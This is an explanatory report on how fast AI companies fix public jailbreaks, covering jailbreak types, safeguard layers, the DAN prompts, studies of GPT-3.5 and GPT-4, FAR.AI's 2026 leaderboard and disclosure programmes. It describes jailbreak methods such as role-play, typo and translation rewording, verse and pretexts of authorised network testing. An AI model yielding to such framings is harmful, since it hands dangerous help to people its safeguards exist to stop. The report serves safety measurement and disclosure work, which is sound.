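# How quickly AI companies patch public jailbreaks, and whether publicity decides what gets fixed first

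## What a jailbreak is and why fixing one differs from patching software

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. The models are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They answer typed requests (prompts), and many now also write code and operate other software. Developers add safeguards, meaning any layer of protection against misuse, to stop the models from doing things like explaining how to build a bomb or helping someone break into a company's network. People have been getting past these safeguards since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they often post their methods.

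The term comes from early iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones by removing limits that Apple had built into the software. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the borrowing "only loosely apt". Jailbreaking a phone changes its software, but jailbreaking a chatbot leaves the model unchanged, which matters a good deal for repairs. The user phrases a request in an unusual way, and the same model that refused the plain version answers it. Kumari's *Explained*, a 2026 newspaper primer, lists the usual disguises, including role-play, coded or translated wording, and a series of innocent-looking questions that drifts towards the forbidden one.

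A fix, which companies also call a "patch" or "mitigation", is any change the company makes that stops a jailbreak from working. How much a fix has to cover depends first on how much the jailbreak unlocked.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a novel. One reader finds that when asked to set a crossword, the bot will include the name of the murderer in a particular book as an answer. The trick reveals little else, so it is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour. Another reader finds an opening passage that makes the bot give away any ending to anyone who asks. This is a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests in a domain.

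Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, draws the same distinction for harmful requests and adds a milder grade. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets only those requests answered. At the other extreme, universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards", according to Anthropic researchers quoted by VentureBeat.

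The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" is not fully settled. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. Its testers found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They built their attacks from publicly documented techniques, so more inventive attacks might still succeed against the last two models.

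The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses a different standard in its draft rating system for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak earns the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. A method that succeeded on half the requests in two such categories could earn that score and still miss FAR.AI's threshold. Whether a company can say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model can therefore depend on which definition it uses.

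Companies and the people who claim to have found jailbreaks also disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such dispute, which began within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026.

### The layers a jailbreak has to get past

The oldest layer is refusal training. A company shows the model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the model learns to decline similar ones. A 2026 Indian Express article on AI guardrails describes the method as only partly effective.

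Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic reports that in its own early automated tests, on a version of Claude from October 2024, classifiers cut the success rate of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a later Anthropic design, a detector that uses very little computing power checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which checks both the user's messages and the model's replies.

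Monitoring works more slowly. Companies search activity records for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. According to The Indian Express, this is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Companies can also limit who gets access to a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

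A prompt that gets past the model's refusals may therefore still be blocked by a classifier. The layering also lets a company make fixes in several places, either in the model or in the system around it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) uses the same division.

All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and people who have a copy can remove the refusal training themselves. The developer can improve the next release but can't change copies people already have, so measuring "time to fix" makes sense mainly for hosted models.

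### Why "fixed" is a matter of degree

If a web form crashes when someone enters a name longer than the program expects, an engineer can find the lines of code that read the name and add a length check. That fixes the flaw for every long name. Software patches sometimes fail, and users put off installing them, but engineers can trace the defect to specific lines of code and repair it there.

A language model has no line of code containing a rule against explaining how to build bombs. Refusal is a tendency learned in training and spread across billions of numerical parameters, and the training examples cannot include every way of framing a request. The model's answers also vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Kumari adds that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and that a jailbreak exploits this conflict by presenting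 a forbidden request as an instruction to follow.

Researchers in Italy recently got harmful answers from 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse, The Indian Express reports. A company could block those particular poems within a day, but it would still have to deal with other poems and then other styles, since Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, regards poetry as just one example of how a change of style can get a request past the guardrails. In a footnote to its Fable 5 post, Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale, published soon afterwards, includes jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model.

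*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested public jailbreaks on successive versions of GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, grouped them by similar wording, and tested 55 from the largest groups. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts with a jailbreak that produce the blocked content. Against the March 2023 version, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the most effective one succeeded 99.8% of the time. Against the November version, the average fell to 10.3% and the highest rate to 47.7%.

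By those numbers, OpenAI had fixed most of them. But when the researchers attached the defeated prompts to a harmless question, such as what one plus one makes, the November model refused that too. They suspected a safeguard that OpenAI had not announced, and the refusal suggests that it reacted to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question. So they altered the prompts' wording. Random typos in 1% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, typos in 5% raised it to 77.8%, and typos in 10% raised it to 85.7%. Machine-translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 60%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

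These percentages overstate the danger somewhat. The test questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, much of which GPT-3.5 answered without any jailbreak, so the average success rate without one was about 41%. The March model answered questions about illegal activity 5.3% of the time without a jailbreak and 51.7% of the time with one. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and the classifiers in front of today's strongest models are much harder to get past than whatever OpenAI deployed in November 2023. The gap between blocking a text and blocking the method behind it remains in newer models.

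Recent figures are still given as fractions. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a finding by the security startup Gray Swan that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test that tries each prompt once can miss.

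Fixing a model can also cause false positives, harmless requests blocked by mistake, which software patches seldom do. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. False positives limit how thorough a fix can be in practice, since a company could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request. A company may sometimes prefer to leave a jailbreak unfixed. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. The Indian Express reports that the loophole was still there weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it. Closing it might have stopped some criminals, but also companies that use Claude to test their own networks.

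A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards for everybody at once, whereas software makers have to wait for customers to install a patch. The slow part is deciding what to block and finding out whether the block still works when someone rewords the jailbreak.

### How a jailbreak becomes public

A jailbreak is public if anyone can find its method online. A screenshot of a shocking answer with the prompt cropped out does not qualify, though it may embarrass the company just as much.

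In 2023 most jailbreaks appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord. Shen and colleagues found that they reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 79% did so only once. Discord is only partly public, since users need an invitation link to enter each server, and members of some servers asked one another not to share prompts elsewhere for fear of detection. One family of prompts appeared on Reddit 142 days after it appeared on Discord. According to The Indian Express, some people who find jailbreaks still keep their methods secret so that companies do not close the loophole first.

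Posts on X can carry a method from a niche forum to a much larger audience within hours, and journalists spread it further. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) introduced the hobby to business readers in April 2023. Research papers, such as the Italian poetry study, also spread methods, and they tend to describe a general technique rather than the single ready-made text a forum post offers. Old material stays useful for a long time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's testers say that some of their successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

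### "Do Anything Now"

The first famous jailbreak was a prompt that told ChatGPT to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a second chatbot not bound by OpenAI's rules. Neowin, citing CNBC, dates it to December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its creator, a college student with the Reddit name walkerspider, told Business Insider that he got the idea from other r/ChatGPT users who were coaxing the chatbot into "evil" versions of itself.

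DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023 and added a game in which the chatbot lost points whenever it refused. According to Know Your Meme, a Twitter post about it the next day drew almost 7,300 likes within a day. On 7 February, Reddit users posted both DAN 6.0 and a shorter variant, "Simple DAN". Vice described users writing a new version each time OpenAI caught up, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. But nobody appears to have logged when each version stopped working, so the version numbers are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI fixed them. Some versions may have been written in response to a fix, and others only because a user thought he could improve the prompt.

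The original family of DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching. By then, longer prompts that combined several tricks were also circulating. They averaged 934 tokens (roughly, words and pieces of words), compared with 426 for the DAN family. Across all the jailbreak prompts in the collection, length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT.

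Two questions from this history remain open for current models. The first is how long fixes take. The time to fix runs from a stated starting event, such as the first public post, to the day the jailbreak stops working. Jailbreaks rarely stop working all at once, so anyone measuring this time also has to state which wordings they tested and what success rate counts as "stopped". The measured time varies a good deal with these choices.

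The second question is whether public exposure or a company's internal testing decides what gets fixed first. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that developers had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as most urgent. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that companies dispute the severity of what outsiders report and set their own timetables for repairs. New filters followed the viral DAN post within days, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was responding to the publicity. A commentator in Business Insider's article pointed out that OpenAI was also using people's queries to build its guardrails. A prompt that thousands of people copy from Reddit will appear thousands of times in the company's own records, and OpenAI could have acted on those without anyone there reading the post.

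## Measuring how long a public jailbreak keeps working

Companies often change their safeguards without announcing it, so outsiders who want to measure how long a fix took usually have to find the end date by testing. They also have to choose among several possible start dates.

### When the clock starts and stops

A tester can start counting when someone first posts the jailbreak, when it spreads widely, or when someone tells the company. Counting from the first post shows how long an attacker could have used the jailbreak, while counting from a report to the company shows how fast the company acted once it definitely knew. Testing whether publicity speeds up repairs requires the date the jailbreak spread widely, which is the most arbitrary of the three because there is no clear moment when a post becomes widely known. A tester can set a threshold, such as 100,000 views, but has to do so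 before looking at the results.

First posts are also easy to miss. Researchers who watched only Reddit would have missed the 142 days that one family of prompts had already been on Discord. The company may have spotted a jailbreak in its own records before anyone posted or reported it, and outsiders can't see that date.

The end point needs the same care, because a company can block the posted text within a day while lightly reworded versions keep working, as the experiments with typos on GPT-3.5 showed. A careful study therefore gives two end dates, one for the posted wording and one for a set of reworded versions that the tester wrote in advance.

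People who share jailbreaks often edit them. Shen and colleagues found one Discord account that refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days in 2023. Researchers have to decide whether the last prompt in such a series is still the same jailbreak as the first. Shen's team used edit distance, which counts the single characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They linked any two prompts whose similarity on this measure passed 0.5, and an algorithm then sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups. This method catches edited copies but misses new prompts that use the same trick in different words, which are probably the ones that get past a block on the original.

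### Testing at intervals

The tester sends the model a fixed list of questions it should refuse, asking each one several times with and without the jailbreak. If the model answers 40% of the questions without the jailbreak, a jailbreak with a 40% success rate adds nothing. It also helps to put a harmless question inside the jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues did. The tester repeats this every week or two and notes which version of the model answered.

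The choice of grader also changes the results a good deal. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic graders with human ones on 640 answers. Searching the answers for set phrases gave the right verdict 75.63% of the time, compared with 67.03% for an AI grader that made a single judgement and 94.84% for one that made three separate judgements. A tester who switched graders halfway through a study could easily mistake the change in grading for a fix.

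If a jailbreak works on one test date and fails on the next, the tester knows only that it stopped working sometime between the two. Statisticians call such a date interval-censored. Using the later test date as the fix date overstates how long each company took, by up to the time between tests, and using the earlier date understates it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone posts a jailbreak on 1 June. It passes 100,000 views on 4 June, and a researcher reports it to the company on 5 June. Starting on 3 June, a tester tries it once a week, asking 20 harmful questions five times each. The posted wording succeeds in 82 of the 100 attempts on 3 June, in 79 on 10 June and in none on 17 June. Ten reworded versions together succeed in 41 of another 100 attempts on 17 June, in 38 on 24 June and in none on 1 July.

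| Clock starts at | Time until the posted wording fails | Time until the reworded versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| First post (1 June) | 9 to 16 days | 23 to 30 days |
| Wide spread (4 June) | 6 to 13 days | 20 to 27 days |
| Report to the company (5 June) | 5 to 12 days | 19 to 26 days |

The company could truthfully say that it blocked the jailbreak within 12 days of hearing about it, even though the jailbreak stayed usable for more than three weeks.

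If a jailbreak fails in all 100 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it worked with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

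The bound for the tester's 100 attempts is 3%. An attacker who tried 50 times at a 3% success rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester might want to lower the bound to 0.1% for very dangerous requests, which takes about 3,000 attempts. Each of the ten reworded versions got only ten attempts in the final test, so the exact formula gives a bound of 26% for any one of them.

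The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester learns less from asking 20 questions five times each than from asking 100 different questions, because a model that has refused a question once tends to refuse it again. The true bound in the example is therefore somewhat higher than 3%.

### Jailbreaks that outlast the study

One jailbreak is weak evidence of a company's usual patching speed, so ideally a tester would follow many. Some of those will still work when the study ends. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a tester checks ten jailbreaks weekly for 12 weeks. Six first fail on days 7, 14, 14, 21, 35 and 56, and the other four still work on day 84.

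The six jailbreaks that stopped working had a median time to fix of 17.5 days, but that figure leaves out the four slowest cases because they were slow. Counting all ten, it took until day 35 for half to stop, which is twice as long. The average for all ten is unknown because the last four were still working when the study closed. Even if the company had fixed all four that day, the average would be 48 days, dating each of the other fixes to the test that found it.

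People post new jailbreaks throughout a study, so the tester will have followed some for months and others for only a week. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics, accounts for these differences. Each time a jailbreak stops working, the estimated share still working falls by an amount that depends on how many working jailbreaks the tester was following. If there were eight, the share falls by an eighth of its current value. If someone posts a jailbreak a week before the study ends and it still works at the end, it counts for that week and then leaves the calculation without counting as fixed.

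This works only if jailbreaks leave the study for reasons unrelated to their chances of being fixed. A company that bans the tester's account may well be the one working hardest on a fix. A company may also retire the model during the study, which ends the jailbreak without fixing it, so the tester should decide beforehand how to count that.

### Checking that the jailbreak ever worked

If a jailbreak fails the first time it is tested, the company may have already fixed it, or it may never have worked. In April 2026, posts on LinkedIn, Instagram and X claimed that users had got McDonald's customer-service chatbot to debug Python code, although it was supposed to stick to McDonald's business. According to an automated news summary on X, the story got 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. Fast Company reported that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the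 matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent. A nearly identical story about Chipotle's chatbot had spread in March. Chipotle's spokeswoman said that post was Photoshopped and that the bot didn't use generative AI.

If a tester had counted from the date of the viral McDonald's post and first tried the trick a week later, it would have failed, and the tester would have recorded a fix within seven days. A few fakes like this in a sample would make companies seem to patch very quickly. They would distort the results most among viral jailbreaks, where one hopes to measure the effect of publicity.

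So researchers should start timing a jailbreak only once someone other than the poster has made it work, preferably within hours of the post. They should list jailbreaks that nobody can reproduce separately, as neither fixed nor unfixed.

The denial in the McDonald's case isn't independent evidence either, since it comes from an unnamed source describing an investigation that outsiders haven't seen. The claim was plausible, because Fast Company also describes users in late 2025 and early 2026 getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. A dozen failed attempts by an outsider to reproduce the behavior on the day of the McDonald's post would have been better evidence than the screenshots or the denial.

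### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024

Three studies ran public jailbreaks against successive versions of OpenAI's models. The studies are now dated, but they come closest to measuring how long a fix takes.

Shen and colleagues also ran their 55 prompts on a version of GPT-3.5 from 13 June 2023. The average success rate was 67.1%, close to the March figure, so nearly all of the fall to 10.3% came between June and November. 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November version. In the main experiment, each prompt got 1,950 attempts (390 questions, five times each), so luck can't explain a drop of that size.

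The share of plain questions that GPT-3.5 answered barely changed over the three versions, from 41.0% to 41.6%, so OpenAI had not simply made the model stricter. By November, GPT-3.5 was less likely to answer a question with one of these prompts added than a question asked outright, which fits with the refusals of harmless questions.

The dates are very coarse, though. The earliest DAN-type prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. If a prompt from that day worked on the June version and failed on the November one, its time to fix was between 156 and 302 days. A fix in late June would give the same result as one in early November.

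The researchers also tried 129 rarely shared prompts from smaller groups. Their average success rate fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but the best prompt's rate fell only from 100% to 86.7%. Three of the prompts, two from Discord and one from the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, and a study of only the famous jailbreaks would have missed them.

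In the study, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. But the researchers measured those success rates on versions of the models from March 2023. The 240 days measure only how long people could find the prompt, which may have stopped working on newer versions long before that period ended.

Their comparison of small and large groups also measures how long people shared prompts. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these groups averaged two accounts and 42 days of sharing. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing what works and drop what doesn't, which seems likely. But part of the difference in duration arises because larger groups have more chances to include a very early or very late prompt. The comparison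 alone can't show that OpenAI took longer to patch popular jailbreaks, let alone why.

Every two weeks, Chu and colleagues ran a set of attacks on whichever versions OpenAI was supplying to developers under the names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories. Success rates on GPT-3.5 dropped sharply on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched that name from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. The hand-written public jailbreaks largely stopped working, and so did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Some attacks that use software to keep rewriting the prompt until it succeeds still worked fairly well. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and success rates on it declined only slightly.

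Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how long some real jailbreaks kept working. Chu and colleagues took their three hand-written jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website that Shen and colleagues say stopped updating after May 2023. The three had therefore been public for more than eight months by the time of the switch. In the main experiment, the most effective one got GPT-3.5 to answer 99% of the questions.

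OpenAI had been offering a version that resisted most such prompts since 6 November 2023. Developers who asked for "GPT-3.5" without specifying a version kept getting the June version for another 102 days. One could date the fix to November, when a resistant version became available, or to February, when those requests began going to it. These tests cover only the access OpenAI sells to developers, and the ChatGPT website may have switched on a different date.

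Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tried prompts from Shen's collection on the same three versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the success rate fell much more slowly, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The gap between 51.3% and Shen's 10.3% is largely due to how each study counted successes. Shen and colleagues measured the share of single attempts that succeeded, which shows how well a typical prompt works. Takemoto tried 24 different jailbreak prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked, which shows how often an attacker could succeed by trying many old prompts.

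Takemoto's figure also includes questions that needed no jailbreak. The November version answered 34.4% of the questions at least once when asked each one 25 times without a jailbreak, so the old prompts added only about 17 percentage points. It answered 10% of the questions about illegal activity with the old prompts and none without them. A second method, which has the model reword each request afresh, had a success rate above 80% on all three versions.

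### A Reddit method that still worked after seven months

Later evidence on lifetimes is thinner. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, began with a jailbreak method that someone had published on Reddit more than seven months earlier. Many of the leading models they tested were still vulnerable to it, including commercial ones. They then built a broader universal jailbreak on the same idea, and it got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried. (Several of the companies they contacted about it never replied.)

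For the vulnerable models, this puts the time from first post to fix at more than seven months, with no upper limit. The paper doesn't list the models, give success rates, or report a second round of tests, so a reader can't tell which companies were slow or check whether they have acted since.

The result may also reflect selection bias, because researchers would have had little reason to write a paper about a method that every company had blocked within a week. It shows that a published jailbreak can keep working on well-known models for more than half a year, but not how often this happens. Some of the models may also have been downloadable, in which case "time to fix" hardly applies.

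### FAR.AI's tests of July 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind FAR.AI's ranking of four models. The researchers gathered 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, plus a few of their own. The techniques include framing a request as fiction, disguising its wording and claiming authority. In the week of 13 July 2026, the researchers tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 chosen by experts. A combination counted as universal if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters mark in at least one domain.

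| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful mainly for comparing the models.

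The table shows zero universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the 1,000 random combinations. If those were a fair sample, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks on either model. But the researchers estimate that there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 or more could still work. They also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which are often stronger. The result is good evidence that these two models resist old public techniques far better than the other two do, but much weaker evidence that nothing public works on them.

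The leaderboard alone can't show how long a jailbreak kept working, because it covers four models in a single week. Calculating how long a technique that succeeded in July 2026 had lasted also requires knowing when it first appeared. The researchers also adapted most techniques instead of copying the posted prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. That expectation agrees with the evidence from 2023, but the leaderboard doesn't test it. The Grok and Gemini results therefore concern reworded jailbreaks, and xAI and Google may have blocked the originals quickly.

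In one part of the work, which compares versions, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which include chemical weapons and cyberattacks, they found at least as many on the newer model as on the older one, so a tester who asked only biology questions would have wrongly recorded a complete fix.

Timm and colleagues sent the affected companies full transcripts of the successful attacks, which gives a date by which each company knew about them. Rerunning the same 1,500 combinations every few weeks would show how long after that date hundreds of jailbreaks kept working. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI plans to add new models as they ship and to keep raising its standard as attacks evolve. That will keep the ranking up to date, but changing the attacks along with the models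 would make it hard to tell when any particular jailbreak stopped working.

### Other repeated testing since 2025

No published study appears to have measured how long jailbreaks typically keep working after they go viral. Several newer projects repeat their tests or compare models of different ages, but they track whole models or broad trends, not individual jailbreaks.

*JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Success rates were generally lower on newer models. The jailbreaks also succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow the complicated instructions and gave off-topic answers. So a public jailbreak can stop working when a company switches to a smaller model, even if nobody has patched it. A tester could catch this by checking whether the failed answers are refusals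 or off-topic.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined real user conversations and found that models' answers became less toxic over time, while users' jailbreak attempts grew no more complex. The paper interprets this as a sign that defences are improving faster than ordinary users' attacks. That may be right on average, but average toxicity can fall even while a particular jailbreak keeps working.

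In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that "jailbreak times" for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. These times measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, not how long a company takes to fix it, so a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find could still work for a year.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has an early version of a benchmark built on widely shared jailbreaks. Testers score a system on ordinary harmful prompts, score it again with the jailbreaks added, and report the difference. This accounts for questions the system would have answered without a jailbreak. To measure how long a fix takes, someone would have to run the benchmark at regular intervals and record when each jailbreak became public.

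The security company F5 publishes monthly scores in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where a higher score means a safer model. In one update, three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost between 10 and 18 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. Such a drop could mean that the model had changed or that F5 had started using newer attacks. To tell the two apart, F5 would have to run last month's attacks alongside this month's and publish the results separately.

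## How companies learn of jailbreaks and rank them

Repeated tests can show roughly when a jailbreak stopped working, but not when the company first heard of it. That date depends on who found the jailbreak and where they sent it. How quickly the company then acts depends partly on how serious it thinks the jailbreak is. In 2026, the industry published two draft schemes for ranking jailbreaks.

### Where the first warning comes from

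A company's own records may contain a jailbreak long before anyone posts it. But a jailbreak that works has usually evaded the classifier that would have flagged it, so the company has to find it later from other signs, such as an account that keeps returning to the same forbidden subject. Anthropic lists this kind of offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals as it writes and can interrupt a harmful answer partway through. Neither company appears to publish how many jailbreaks it finds in its own records or how long people had been using them.

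Companies also attack their own models, a practice called red teaming. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up from harmless questions. Microsoft said the attack could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that Google does extensive red teaming for severe kinds of misuse.

Outside testers do some of this work. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI developers and holds jailbreak contests for a community of more than 23,000 people, which help it spot new techniques. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over them. FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release. Much of what these testers find stays private. If a tester reported a jailbreak to a company in March and someone else posted it publicly in June, an outsider would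 measure the time to a patch from June and underestimate it by three months.

Many people who find jailbreaks simply publish them on X, according to Gleave. None of the six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) appears to have said publicly how it monitors X, Reddit or Discord, or whether anyone has that job. Someone probably does, but the date of a viral post is still only a guess at when the right team saw it.

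A journalist's request for comment gives a firmer date for when a company learned of a jailbreak. WIRED asked four companies about FAR.AI's July 2026 tests. Anthropic's spokesperson credited the company's investment in safeguards, and Shah replied that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. OpenAI and xAI (which now calls itself SpaceXAI) did not respond. xAI may still have acted, since FAR.AI had separately sent its transcripts to the affected companies.

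Governments are becoming another source of information about jailbreaks. The White House has completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Officials have reportedly held talks with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the White House hasn't confirmed that any of them will submit a model. Testing what a model can do is not quite the same as testing its safeguards, but testers who try to get hacking help from a model with safeguards will learn something about both.

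Companies also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update on threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026. Gleave wants the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated repairs between software companies since 1988. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and works only if AI companies choose to engage.

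### What the bounty programmes accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but only those within its stated scope. Most of the rules come from ordinary computer security and cover flaws that let someone steal company data or get into another user's account, for example. Several companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks.

In August 2026, Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their account covers five of the six companies:

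| Company | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An open programme for cyber jailbreaks, and a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The cyber programme covers only Fable 5 and pays nothing; the weapons bounty requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | A bounty for the same kinds of weapons | Requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
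| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme |
| xAI | A safety email address | xAI excludes "model issues" from its bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Meta excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme |

The sources don't describe Microsoft's scope rules. Microsoft helped draft Anthropic's severity scale, but an outsider can't tell from that where to report a jailbreak of a Microsoft product.

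The two weapons bounties cover the most dangerous subjects but leave large gaps. If OpenAI or Anthropic turns a researcher down, or the researcher refuses to sign, that researcher has no official way to report a biological-weapons jailbreak to the company. Gleave also objects to programmes that run for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack, because people find jailbreaks all year.

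Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports for many companies. Submitters don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Gleave argues that Anthropic treats cyber reports so differently from reports about weapons because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Anthropic opened the cyber programme soon after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak.

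The timing fits his argument, but a company could plausibly want tighter secrecy around a biological-weapons jailbreak simply because its details may be riskier to circulate. That risk might justify a ban on publishing the prompt, but it's harder to see why it would justify Anthropic's rule that participants need its consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

Even an open programme needs a rule for what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 about computer security into four categories:

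- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into systems to test their defences, writing working exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Security professionals do much of this every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can limit access to people it trusts.
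- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and analysing malware to see how it works. Any blocks here are probably false positives.

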